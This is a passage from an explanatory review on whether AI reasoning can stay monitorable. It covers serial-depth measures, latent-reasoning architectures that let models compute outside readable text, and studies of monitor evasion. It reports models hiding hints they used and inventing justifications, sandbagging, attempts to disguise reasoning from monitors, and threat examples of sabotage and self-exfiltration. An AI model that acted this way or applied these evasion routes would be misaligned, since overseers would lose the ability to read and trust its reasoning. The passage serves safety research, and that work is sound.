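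The rule can give a very different answer from the judgement of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In some experimental systems, the model passes on a probability-weighted mixture of likely tokens at each step instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as readable because they still consist of tokens and the training is unchanged, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such mixtures when it learned from text. For a chain of 1,000 steps, the two views give amounts of serial computation between readable tokens that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

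### Why Gemma 3 1B has two depths

NLS depth also uses different gates, each of which can compute any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns one. A circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. Sheffield and colleagues prefer this fixed limit to a polynomial one because "polynomial" describes how size grows across a family of networks and means little for a single network.

For an ordinary transformer in which every layer looks at the whole text, they give a rule of thumb:

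NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and a maximum text of 32,768 tokens, so the logarithms are 11 and 15:

26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976

A detailed count by Sheffield and colleagues gives a depth of 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. It gives a typical layer a depth of 73 instead of 169.

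Part of the difference comes from the more powerful gates. A single gate can multiply two numbers by their weights, add the products and apply ReLU, which would take three gates in a row under the older rules. The model stores its vectors as 16-bit numbers, so two of them fit on one wire and many sums need one round fewer. In the extreme case, one of these gates could replace the entire small network with a depth of 9, because that network's output depends on only one number. A real model has to combine thousands of numbers, and no choice of two-input gate can avoid that.

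The rest comes from looking harder for a shallow circuit. Normalisation accounts for 82 of the 169 steps in the older count, including 14 inside attention. But rescaling a vector before a matrix multiplication gives the same result as rescaling it afterwards, so a circuit can compute the scale during the multiplication. This needs only ordinary arithmetic, so the older rules allow it too, and 4,490 isn't the lowest possible figure even under those rules.

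The two results are compatible because both are upper bounds, but they show that a depth is meaningful only when compared with other depths from the same method. A depth also doesn't count the steps in an argument. In a typical layer, 62 of the 73 steps are spent multiplying numbers and adding up the products, so a depth of 1,954 corresponds to far fewer than 1,954 swaps of the cups.

### Little growth in open models

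Sheffield and colleagues found that no open model that reasons in writing has an NLS depth above 17,000. The designs of closed models are secret, but the researchers would be surprised if any had more than twice that depth. The figures from the Google DeepMind program, such as 21,235 for Gemma 4, are on a different scale, so they don't contradict this finding.

Depth has also grown little in recent years. Across open models, it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many of these parameters. Standard advice for training efficiently is to increase parameters with the square root of training computation. Together, these relations imply that doubling the depth takes about 256 times the training computation. The leading models' training computation has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, depth would double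 every three to four years.

Developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write longer chains of thought. This leaves opaque depth, the amount of serial computation a model can do between readable tokens, unchanged. Opaque depth has grown slowly, but it would grow faster if developers ran the same layers repeatedly for each token or passed vectors instead of tokens from step to step.

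Kimi K3 is a recent exception among open models. It uses a variant of DeltaNet, which gives it more depth per layer than an ordinary transformer. Merging the updates to a DeltaNet state takes about log T rounds, and each round is a matrix multiplication that adds its own depth. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if Kimi K3 had reached the same depth by stacking layers.

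### What depth leaves out

Nobody can find the exact depth of a large network in practice, because that would mean ruling out every shallower circuit. For safety, an upper bound on depth is more useful than a lower bound. A low upper bound proves that the model can't compute anything in one pass that needs a deeper circuit, though a high upper bound may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit yet.

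Brown-Cohen and colleagues worry that circuit depth could also understate how much serial reasoning a network does. The shallowest circuit for a function might be an impractical one that replaces a long chain of hidden reasoning with a huge amount of parallel work. The polynomial limit rules out complete lookup tables, but other impractical circuits may remain, so they suggest considering only "natural" or "reasonable" circuits, which experts would have to pick.

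DiffusionGemma's estimated serial depth depends heavily on which points count as readable. The model revises a block of 256 tokens in repeated passes. Each pass gives the next one the current tokens and a vector for each position, which is an average over possible tokens weighted by their probabilities. If those vectors are unreadable, the longest opaque path runs through all the passes. Engels and colleagues put its depth at 608,016, assuming the maximum of 48 passes, which is 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma 4 model it came from. If the vectors are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

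To test which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues cut each vector down to its eight most likely tokens. The model did just as well on math, science and programming tests. The tokens with substantial probability were mostly guesses at the final text at or near the same position, which supports the lower figure. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive, and Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model.

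NLS depth avoids some of these disputes because it doesn't depend on what the model ends up writing. If reinforcement learning gradually makes a chain of thought impossible to follow, every token still counts as readable and the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues defined it this way so that a developer can work out the depth from the model's design and training plan before training starts. A low NLS depth therefore shows only that the reasoning passes through tokens that once had ordinary meanings, not that anyone understands it.

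In an earlier version of the paper, Redwood Research considered requiring the chain of thought to stay legible. A company that wanted a low figure would then have a reason to train its models to write clean English, and that training could make the text less faithful to the computation behind it. The company also couldn't know its figure in advance.

Operations that involve little computation can also inflate the measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs an operation twice in each of its 61 layers to normalise a table of numbers over and over. Each of these 122 runs adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. The operation takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it couldn't carry out any hidden planning. Leaving it out lowers the model's depth by only 25%, because the rest of the network contains another long path. Sheffield and colleagues call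 this inflation a flaw in their definition. They suggest giving less weight to paths that involve little computation, but haven't worked out how.

Opaque depth also doesn't measure width, or how much computation happens in parallel. If many models that already had very high opaque depth started sending one another vectors instead of text, the longest path might hardly change, but people could no longer read their communication. Sheffield and colleagues propose separately measuring the total computation that a group of models can do without passing through readable tokens.

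There is a bigger gap between a model's depth and what the model can do with that depth. Depth in open models has been doubling no faster than every three to four years, while the no-CoT time horizon was doubling about once a year even before GPT-6 Astra. Two models of equal depth can therefore differ greatly in how much they can do without writing. But depth, unlike a test result, doesn't depend on the model's effort or the tester's prompting. Sheffield and colleagues recommend using depth alongside direct tests, and in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to publish this kind of evidence.

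We still have little evidence on how closely depth and monitorability are related. Sheffield and colleagues argue that deeper models will be harder to monitor, but they don't test this by comparing models of different depths. Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, which suggests that having 28.6 times the depth doesn't make it 28.6 times less transparent. But their tests used answers that spanned several blocks, and the model passes only text from one finished block to the next. Reasoning that fits inside a single block could be harder to follow.

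## Can a model do long serial computation without readable tokens?

A model can carry a long calculation in its internal vectors if some of them return to an earlier layer. In an ordinary transformer, only the chosen token does. Researchers have built several kinds of model that send back something else, and most of them work to some degree, at least in small networks. They differ a lot in how much hidden serial work they allow. For a network with L layers that writes T tokens, the longest computation outside readable text is roughly:

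| Design | What returns to an earlier layer | Longest hidden computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The chosen token | L layers |
| Looped transformer with R loops | The vectors at all positions, before the token comes out | R × L layers |
| COCONUT | The last layer's vector, in place of a token | L layers × hidden steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The last layer's vector, along with the token | L × T layers |
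| Soft tokens | A weighted mixture of tokens | L layers × mixtures |
| Abstract tokens | A token with no human meaning | L layers × abstract tokens |

In a looped transformer, the limit on hidden depth stays the same however much the model writes, but in the four designs below it, hidden depth can keep growing as the model reasons.

### Looped transformers

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the tokens into vectors, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers produce the prediction. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the network stores only eight. The block starts from random numbers and receives the vectors from the first two layers again at every loop, so the result still depends on the input.

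During training, the number of loops varies at random around an average of about 32, and the program works out corrections to the block from only the last eight loops. All positions in a text go through each loop together, so the transformer can still train on them in parallel. Looping does require more arithmetic, and training Huginn took nearly as much of it as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters on the same text.

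The first two training runs failed. In one, each loop mixed the positions further until the network had almost the same vector for every token. In the other, the network learned to ignore the vectors from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. Geiping and colleagues changed the normalisation and lowered the learning rate, and the third run went smoothly for 800 billion tokens.

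They also trained a twin that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 10% of the school math problems in GSM8K and the twin solved 2%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, the gap was proportionally smaller (81% against 73%). By the end of training, Huginn solved 42% of GSM8K with 32 loops and none with one loop. The models could write out their working in these tests, so the loops were in addition to a chain of thought.

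The comparison with the twin isn't quite fair, because Huginn ran about 16 times as many layers per token. The comparison shows that loops can make up for missing parameters, but not that they are the best use of computation. OLMo 2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text, got 66% on GSM8K.

Later looped models did better with fewer loops. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four loops, the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), the two versions have 24 and 48 layers, so four loops take each token through 96 or 192 layers. Zhu and colleagues found that looping doesn't increase a network's capacity to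 store facts, which stays at about 2 bits per parameter, but makes the network much better at combining them.

Ouro also has a gate that can stop the loop early on easy tokens. Without a correction, the gate tends to run the maximum number of loops every time. The last loops then get most of the training, which makes them better and the gate even more likely to use them. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by rewarding the gate for spreading its choices across different numbers of loops.

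Extra loops bring diminishing returns. Huginn nearly reaches its best score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, after about eight loops. On ARC, a set of harder science questions, it levels off after 8 to 12 loops if the prompt contains only the question, and after 32 if the prompt also contains 25 to 50 solved examples. Each loop also makes the user wait longer and, in standard software, adds another set of stored results for later tokens, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. That paper recommends looping only once in its subtitle. But loops don't fill up the context as written reasoning does, which *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists as an advantage of its own looped design.

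### What loops can replace in theory

A looped transformer with a fixed number of loops is a deeper transformer with repeated parameters, so one forward pass still solves only problems in TC0. It becomes more powerful if the number of loops grows with the input length n, even as slowly as log n.

The network can track the five cups in about log n loops, doing one round of merging per loop. Finding a route through one-way streets works similarly. After one loop the network has computed which junctions are at most two streets apart, after two loops at most four, and after k loops at most 2ᵏ. Ten loops are enough for 1,000 junctions if the network has enough blank positions to store the results for all the pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal's general method for chains of thought takes about n² tokens, or a million here.

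By contrast, writing about log n tokens doesn't take a transformer beyond TC0. A loop helps more than a token on these problems because it updates every position at once, while writing a token adds only one position.

Chains of thought have the advantage on P-complete problems, which a chain of polynomial length can solve. As with text diffusion, about log n rounds of parallel work can't solve them if P ≠ NC, as is usually assumed.

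A looped transformer can match a chain of thought if it runs as many loops as the chain has tokens. Zhu and colleagues credit Saunshi and colleagues with a formal connection between looping and hidden steps of thought. The network gets one blank position for each token of the chain, and each loop fills in the next one. For strictly serial work, this takes more computation than writing the chain with the same layers, because each loop processes all the positions again, while an ordinary model reuses its stored results and computes only the new token.

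At realistic sizes, a fixed number of loops is hard to distinguish from log n loops. Huginn's 32 loops would be enough to merge a million swaps if the network learned to do one round of merging per loop. They wouldn't be enough for a calculation with 1,000 steps that can't be merged.

### COCONUT and its training problem

Hidden depth can grow with the reasoning only if the model passes vectors from one position to the next. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early attempt, COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought". It was built at Meta from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. After the question, the model switches to a hidden mode, where it feeds the vector from its last layer into its first layer as the next input instead of choosing a token. After a set number of these steps, it returns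 to ordinary text and gives its answer.

The model learns this in stages, training first on written solutions. Then one or two hidden vectors replace the first written step, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps are left. Training only requires the vectors to help predict the text that follows, not to reproduce the missing words.

Hao and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. In one, they used the same stages but replaced the written steps with identical pause tokens, which carry no results back to the first layer. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path of up to six steps through a network of statements such as "every lempus is a rorpus". The scores are percentages:

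| How GPT-2 reasons | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| It writes out the steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Hidden vectors, trained in stages (COCONUT) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens, trained in stages | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Hidden vectors, without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| It answers immediately | 16.5 | 76.7 |

Pause tokens did just as well as COCONUT's vectors on ProsQA, so COCONUT's large gain there must come mostly from the training in stages. GSM8K gives better evidence that the vectors themselves help, because COCONUT beat the pause tokens by ten points there, though it was still nine points behind ordinary written reasoning.

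A hidden vector seems able to hold several options at once. When Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words after one hidden step, it spread its probability over several next concepts, with 33% on the most likely one. After two hidden steps, it put 87% on a concept from a different branch. A written chain would have had to pick one branch at the start. Hao and colleagues cite later theoretical work showing that a model can solve some problems more efficiently with hidden vectors than with tokens, because the vectors can represent several paths at once.

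Training was the main obstacle. Training with n hidden steps requires n + 1 passes one after another, because each vector depends on the one before. This is practical for six steps but not for the thousands in a modern chain of thought. The model also learned nothing useful without written solutions to start from, as the fourth row of the table shows. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) later applied the same training in stages to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, again with at most six stages.

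### The full-bandwidth transformer

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, presented in August 2026, avoids much of this difficulty. The model still writes an ordinary token at every step. But the input for the next step combines that token with the last layer's vector:

input = (W₁ h) ⊙ σ(W₂ e)

Here h is the last layer's vector from the previous position and e is the vector for the token just written. W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The function σ turns each entry of W₂e into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. So the token determines how much of each part of the hidden vector gets through.

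Implementing this directly would make training serial, as in an RNN. Wang and colleagues instead train by running the network over the whole text two or three times. The first pass is ordinary. For the second, they shift all the last-layer vectors one position to the right, combine them with the tokens and process every position in parallel again. Three passes let a vector influence the next two positions. During generation, the feedback continues for as long as the model writes.

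The extra passes add computation, but the model needs them only near the end of training. In one schedule, 75% of training used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, which raised the total computation by 28%. The model's predictions then stayed stable for 1,000 feedback steps, whereas without the three-pass portion they became unstable when the model ran for more steps than it had trained on. But when Wang and colleagues doubled the training text to 400 billion tokens, the same schedule failed, and they had to use three passes throughout the last quarter of training.

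That model has a billion parameters. The table gives its scores after instruction tuning, in percent, next to those of ordinary transformers of the same size:

| Model and training text | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback off | 68.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 |
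| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback on | 73.1 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 42.3 |

GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and the other two test programming. On three of the four tests, the model with feedback on beat the ordinary one trained on 2.5 times as much text. Its pretraining used 1.5 times the computation per token, but still less in total than that ordinary model's. In the last row the model also processed the question twice. Feedback slowed writing by only 2.3%.

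Wang and colleagues note that their design doesn't increase the total serial depth of writing a text. An ordinary model with 24 layers that writes 500 tokens also has paths through 12,000 layers, but every such path goes through the written tokens. In the full-bandwidth model, a path can run entirely through vectors, so the longest opaque stretch grows 500-fold, from 24 layers to 12,000. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes chains of thought harder to monitor, and suggest developing tools that read the vectors directly.

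However, the trained model seems to use very little of that depth. Wang and colleagues took four of its solutions to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's stored results from the text alone. After three parallel passes, the reconstruction was within about 1.2% of the originals and predicted the same next token 99.88% of the time. Even with the true vectors as input, rounding caused an error of about 1%. If three passes are enough to recover the hidden state, the hidden computation behind it was only about three passes (72 layers) deep, and anything the model needed for longer was in the text.

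This is probably because the model was never trained on more than three passes in a row. Reinforcement learning with the feedback switched on could lead a model to use longer hidden chains, but nobody has published such a test on this design. For now, the written reasoning gets only slightly shorter. In one comparison, the median solution to a MATH-500 problem fell from 486 to 467 tokens. The effect was larger when the model had no examples to imitate and smaller after instruction tuning, perhaps because the examples came from models that write everything out.

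### Mixtures of tokens

A simpler method needs no change to the network and no training. At each step the model computes a probability for every token, then feeds back the average of all the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities, instead of the vector for a single chosen token. If the model gives "five" a probability of 60% and "six" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "five" plus 0.4 times the vector for "six". When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most likely token, the model returns to writing ordinary text.

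*Soft Thinking* (2025) reports that this makes models more accurate at mathematics and programming and shortens their reasoning. It says models improve because a mixture lets them explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) disputes this explanation. Models learn from text in which every position holds one definite word, so they are not trained to follow several lines at once. Reinforcement learning could train them to do so, and *SofT-GRPO* (2025) reports that a version designed for mixtures does better than reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens.

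A mixture carries less information than COCONUT's vectors because it passes on only the probabilities for the next token and leaves out everything else in the last layer. If one token has nearly all the probability, the mixture is almost the same as that token, and a person could read it as that token.

### Tokens with no human meaning

A model can also reason in discrete tokens that aren't words. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to existing models, with names like TOKEN_A and initially no meaning. The model writes up to 128 of these tokens and then answers in ordinary text.

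To give the new tokens a use, Ramji and colleagues placed a written solution before them during training. The model could attend to the solution while processing the new tokens, but when it wrote the answer it could attend only to the question and the new tokens. Anything useful in the solution therefore had to pass through the vectors at those tokens. They then trained the model to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, they used reinforcement learning to reward the sequences that led to good answers.

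With Ramji and colleagues' method, Qwen3-8B solved 90.8% of MATH-500 problems using an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words solved 92.6% using an average of 1,671 tokens. That is a large saving in tokens for a small loss in accuracy, but Ramji and colleagues switched off the model's built-in reasoning mode, so they didn't compare their method with the best written reasoning the model could do.

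The abstract tokens may also contribute less than these scores suggest. When Ramji and colleagues cut them off after 32, accuracy fell to 84.6%, slightly below the 85.8% of a model trained without any worked solutions. The later tokens therefore add only about six points. The model averaged 3,438 tokens per problem on the harder AIME problems, and at most 128 of those were abstract. At least 96% were ordinary text, so the model was presumably still doing most of its reasoning in words.

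Reinforcement learning alone, without the written solutions, didn't produce a useful private language. The model scored 82.0%, about the same as before any training. As with COCONUT, the hidden reasoning had to start from reasoning in words.

### Hidden depth from a shared cache

Limiting the number of loops in a looped transformer doesn't always limit hidden depth, because hidden depth also depends on which stored results later tokens can read. Normally each loop has its own cache, so a token in its third loop, for example, can read only what earlier tokens produced in their third loop. Information can move to later loops but not to earlier ones, so the longest hidden path has as many loops as a single token gets.

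Keeping a separate cache for each loop takes a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues tried having loops share cache space. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has space for only five sets of results. Loop 6 overwrites the results of loop 1, loop 7 overwrites those of loop 2, and so on. When the model starts loop 1 on the next token, it reads the results of loop 6 from the previous token. By loop 6 on the new token, it has built on those results, and it stores the new ones for the token after that.

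Each token therefore adds about five loops to the hidden path. After 1,000 tokens the path can be about 5,000 loops long, though no token gets more than ten loops. The model still has to write tokens to get this depth, but they could be any tokens, because the results pass through the cache. Dots, which add no depth to an ordinary transformer, could add depth to this model.

Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's loop from the previous token's final vectors instead of random numbers. This saved one or two loops per token, but it also created another hidden path of computation that gets longer as the text does. Huginn needed no extra training for this or for sharing results among loops, and sharing four sets of results among all the loops didn't lower its score on a conversation test.

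Huginn may not use this path for long calculations, because it was trained with separate caches and its training never rewarded using the path. Training with a shared cache would teach the model to use it, but each token's early loops would then have to wait for the previous token's late loops. The model could no longer be trained on all tokens in parallel unless the developer approximated the process with a few passes, as Wang and colleagues do. Still, the hidden depth of a looped model depends on how its cache works as well as how many loops it runs.

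The same problem can arise over longer periods if a model has an opaque memory. AI agents now usually keep notes in text, which people can read. A future system could instead store vectors and load them in a later session, so hidden computation could continue across sessions. Redwood Research considers this somewhat less worrying than COCONUT, because the model would use the memory less often than once per token. It puts test-time training in a similar category. In that method, a model adjusts its own parameters while it works on a task, so the parameters can act as a memory. The risk is greater if developers train the model to make these adjustments useful, because it would then be learning what to store.

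### Why models still reason in words

Four obstacles kept these designs from replacing written reasoning: serial training, instability, weak results and having only words to learn from. By late 2026, some of these obstacles had become much smaller.

The need for serial training no longer rules out models that feed high-level results back to lower layers, at least when they learn from existing text. The feedback transformer, an early design of this kind that Fan and colleagues described in 2020, had to process its training text one token at a time. The full-bandwidth transformer gets similar feedback with 28% to 50% more computation. Wang and colleagues list five related designs from May to September 2026 and see no reason to expect any one of them to do best. But training with so little extra computation seems to produce shallow hidden reasoning. Teaching a model to use thousands of hidden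 steps would probably still require running thousands of steps in a row.

Training is still unstable, although researchers have found practical remedies. They don't know why three passes are enough for the full-bandwidth transformer, and a schedule that worked at 200 billion tokens failed at 400 billion. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would want a more dependable method.

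Hidden feedback also makes reinforcement learning harder. To calculate how likely a model with hidden feedback is to write a given text, the developer has to run it through the text one token at a time to recover its vectors, while an ordinary transformer can process all the tokens in parallel. Wang and colleagues found that three parallel passes give a good approximation, but they haven't tested this in reinforcement learning. Their design also doesn't yet work with methods that predict several tokens at once, which many companies use to speed up their models.

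Of these designs, looped models have gone furthest at scale. The Ouro models match ordinary models about three times their size, though Ouro and Huginn are both small compared with the leading models. Both can still write a chain of thought, so their loops supplement written reasoning instead of replacing it. Wang and colleagues pretrained a billion-parameter model with hidden recurrence from token to token, the largest such run they know of. No public result shows such a model beating a leading reasoning model on long problems, though a company could have an unpublished one.

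The need for written examples has changed least. COCONUT and the abstract tokens both failed without them, and the full-bandwidth transformer still writes ordinary text. So even developers who would like to do without words have a use for them. But this need protects readability only during training, because a model that has learned from written solutions can later stop writing them.

The effect of added hidden depth on safety depends on how much is added. A network that runs 60 layers twice has the same depth as one with 120 separate layers, and Redwood Research doesn't treat it as a new kind of system. Even so, doubling a model's depth by looping adds as much hidden depth as several years of ordinary growth. Passing vectors along for 1,000 steps would multiply the depth by 1,000.

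A developer can also easily increase the number of loops in a model like Huginn after training, which raises the limit on its hidden computation. Huginn trained with about 32 loops on average, but Geiping and colleagues got one of its best GSM8K scores by running it with 64.

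## If a task needs written reasoning, does the writing reveal what matters for safety?

Leading models still reason mostly in words, which a monitor can read. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, give two reasons to expect that text to be useful. The first, necessity, is the argument from serial computation that part of a complicated harmful plan has to go through the text. The second, propensity, is that models tend to think in text even when they could manage without it, and what they write is often explicit. Korbak and colleagues quote reasoning with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

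A model's propensity to write down reasoning it could do without writing is the weaker support for monitoring, because nothing in the architecture enforces it. A model that learned that someone was reading its reasoning could stop writing down revealing thoughts whenever the task was easy enough. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from this propensity and how much from the need to reason in writing.

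### From "must write" to "a monitor can tell"

Suppose an AI agent sets out to sabotage a piece of software. Its need to write exposes the plan only if all of these are true:

- The sabotage takes more serial computation than the model can do in one forward pass.
- The model can't carry the intermediate results in vectors instead of tokens.
- The tokens have roughly their ordinary meanings.
- The text includes the steps that make the plan harmful, as well as the harmless ones.
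- The monitor recognises those steps.

The proofs about circuits show only that something has to pass through the tokens if the first two conditions hold. The remaining questions are empirical. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, but they think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's control. They expect the text to be readable by default, but say it could contain only harmless-looking reasoning, even on a hard task.

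*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out a similar chain of five conditions and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem at once, the paper recommends looking at the earliest condition in the chain that failed.

A central quantity in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) is I(Z;O|X), where X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. It measures how much information the chain gives about the output beyond what the prompt provides. If it is zero, reading the chain can't help anyone predict what the model will do. But a high value isn't enough for safety monitoring, because a chain may determine exactly which program the model will write and still contain nothing about why the model chose it.

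### Clues that take working out

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested what happens when the behaviour itself needs reasoning. Its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B maths problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer. A model that then got the answer right had almost certainly used the clue. Using the clue stood in for the kind of misbehaviour that a monitor should catch.

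METR wrote 131 clues. Some stated the answer, while others required a calculation. One was an email exchange about a brainteaser, and the reader had to solve it and add 4 to the result. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR also asked the models to solve them without writing any reasoning first. It counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if a model answering this way gave the right number at most 1% of the time.

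Across 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out, and those three may be labelling errors. METR also built a detector that was given the maths problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did about as well with clues that the models didn't need to work out.

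METR deliberately set a loose standard for the reasoning. A model given the clue "7 + 8 * 2" could meet it by writing that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then wondering what 16 plus 7 is. The dream is made up, but a reader can see the whole calculation. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) defend this kind of standard in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* with the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication. Its reasoning is not completely faithful, but anyone who knows the missing step can still follow it.

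The set-up was artificial in ways that probably made detection easier. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR had to instruct the models forcefully to use them. The runs without clues also involved easier problems, which the models could sometimes solve. An error rate that looks small in a test can also be too high in practice. If one run in 1,000 involved misbehaviour, a detector with METR's error rates would raise about 39 alarms for every real case.

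Expert testers then spent 119 hours trying to prompt the models into disguising their reasoning. Their prompts made the reasoning less faithful on easy clues but not on hard ones, and the detector still worked. METR notes that training might get models to disguise their reasoning even though prompting did not.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found something similar in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), where they asked models to evade a monitor while doing tasks that required written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reports that the models succeeded only when they got detailed strategies or repeated attempts. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring in these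 experiments as perfect or close to it. Emmons and colleagues concluded that monitoring had failed in earlier work because the tasks were so easy that the models computed their answers first and wrote the reasoning afterwards to justify them.

### OpenAI's three kinds of test

METR's clues are one narrow case. In December 2025 OpenAI released a broader set of 13 evaluations with the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises. They come in three kinds:

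| Test | What the researchers set up | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the prompt, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change affected the answer |
| Process | They choose a problem that has only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | They choose a task where they can check the output for something like cheating | Whether the model cheated |

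The score, called g-mean², is the monitor's true-positive rate (for example, the share of cheating runs it flags) multiplied by its true-negative rate (the share of honest runs it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags everything gets 1 × 0 = 0, one that flips a coin gets 0.25, and a perfect one gets 1. Duzan and Cooper Stickland put the overall result for this suite at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, which a monitor would get by being right about 84% to 89% of the time on both kinds of run.

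Intervention tests have to estimate how many answers a hint caused, because nobody can see whether it caused a particular one. Suppose a model picks option C 20% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. Then the hint must have caused at least (60 − 20)/60, or two thirds, of the C answers in the hinted runs. If the monitor finds signs of the hint in only one third of all the C answers in those runs, it has caught at most half of the ones the hint caused, so its true-positive rate is scored as 50%.

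Chance can distort this calculation when the hint has little effect. One evaluation seemed to show that sandbagging became harder to monitor late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped following the hint to sandbag, so the score was measuring noise. They now use some of the samples to decide whether a hint has an effect and the rest to calculate the score.

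OpenAI found that in almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the reasoning than with only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor, so developers can make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be nearly as capable, but it takes more computation to run, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

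This fits the argument about serial computation, since a larger network can do more in each pass and has less need to write. But the need for written reasoning can't explain all of the benefit of extra text. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint, and the reasoning they wrote in response improved monitoring further. The models wrote that text after answering, so they couldn't have needed it to produce the original answer.

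OpenAI's scores varied between tests, and monitoring did very badly on one about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though OpenAI warned that larger runs might. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

The best-known evidence against relying on written reasoning comes from a 2025 Anthropic study that added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When an answer depended on a hint, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. When the hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

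Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

A model can read "the answer is A" and lean towards A within a single pass, so these hints, unlike METR's harder clues, don't require written reasoning. Anthropic says its tasks weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought. When METR tried three of Anthropic's hints on the models in its own study, every model could extract the answer immediately. The experiments therefore show that a model's propensity to write about what influences it is unreliable, but they barely test the argument from necessity.

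Chance may also explain some of the cases where a model doesn't mention a hint. METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 science questions without any hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. So a model that changes its answer after seeing a hint might have changed it anyway. Anthropic corrected for random guessing in its later work, but METR points out that the correction misses cases where a model rules out some options and guesses among the rest.

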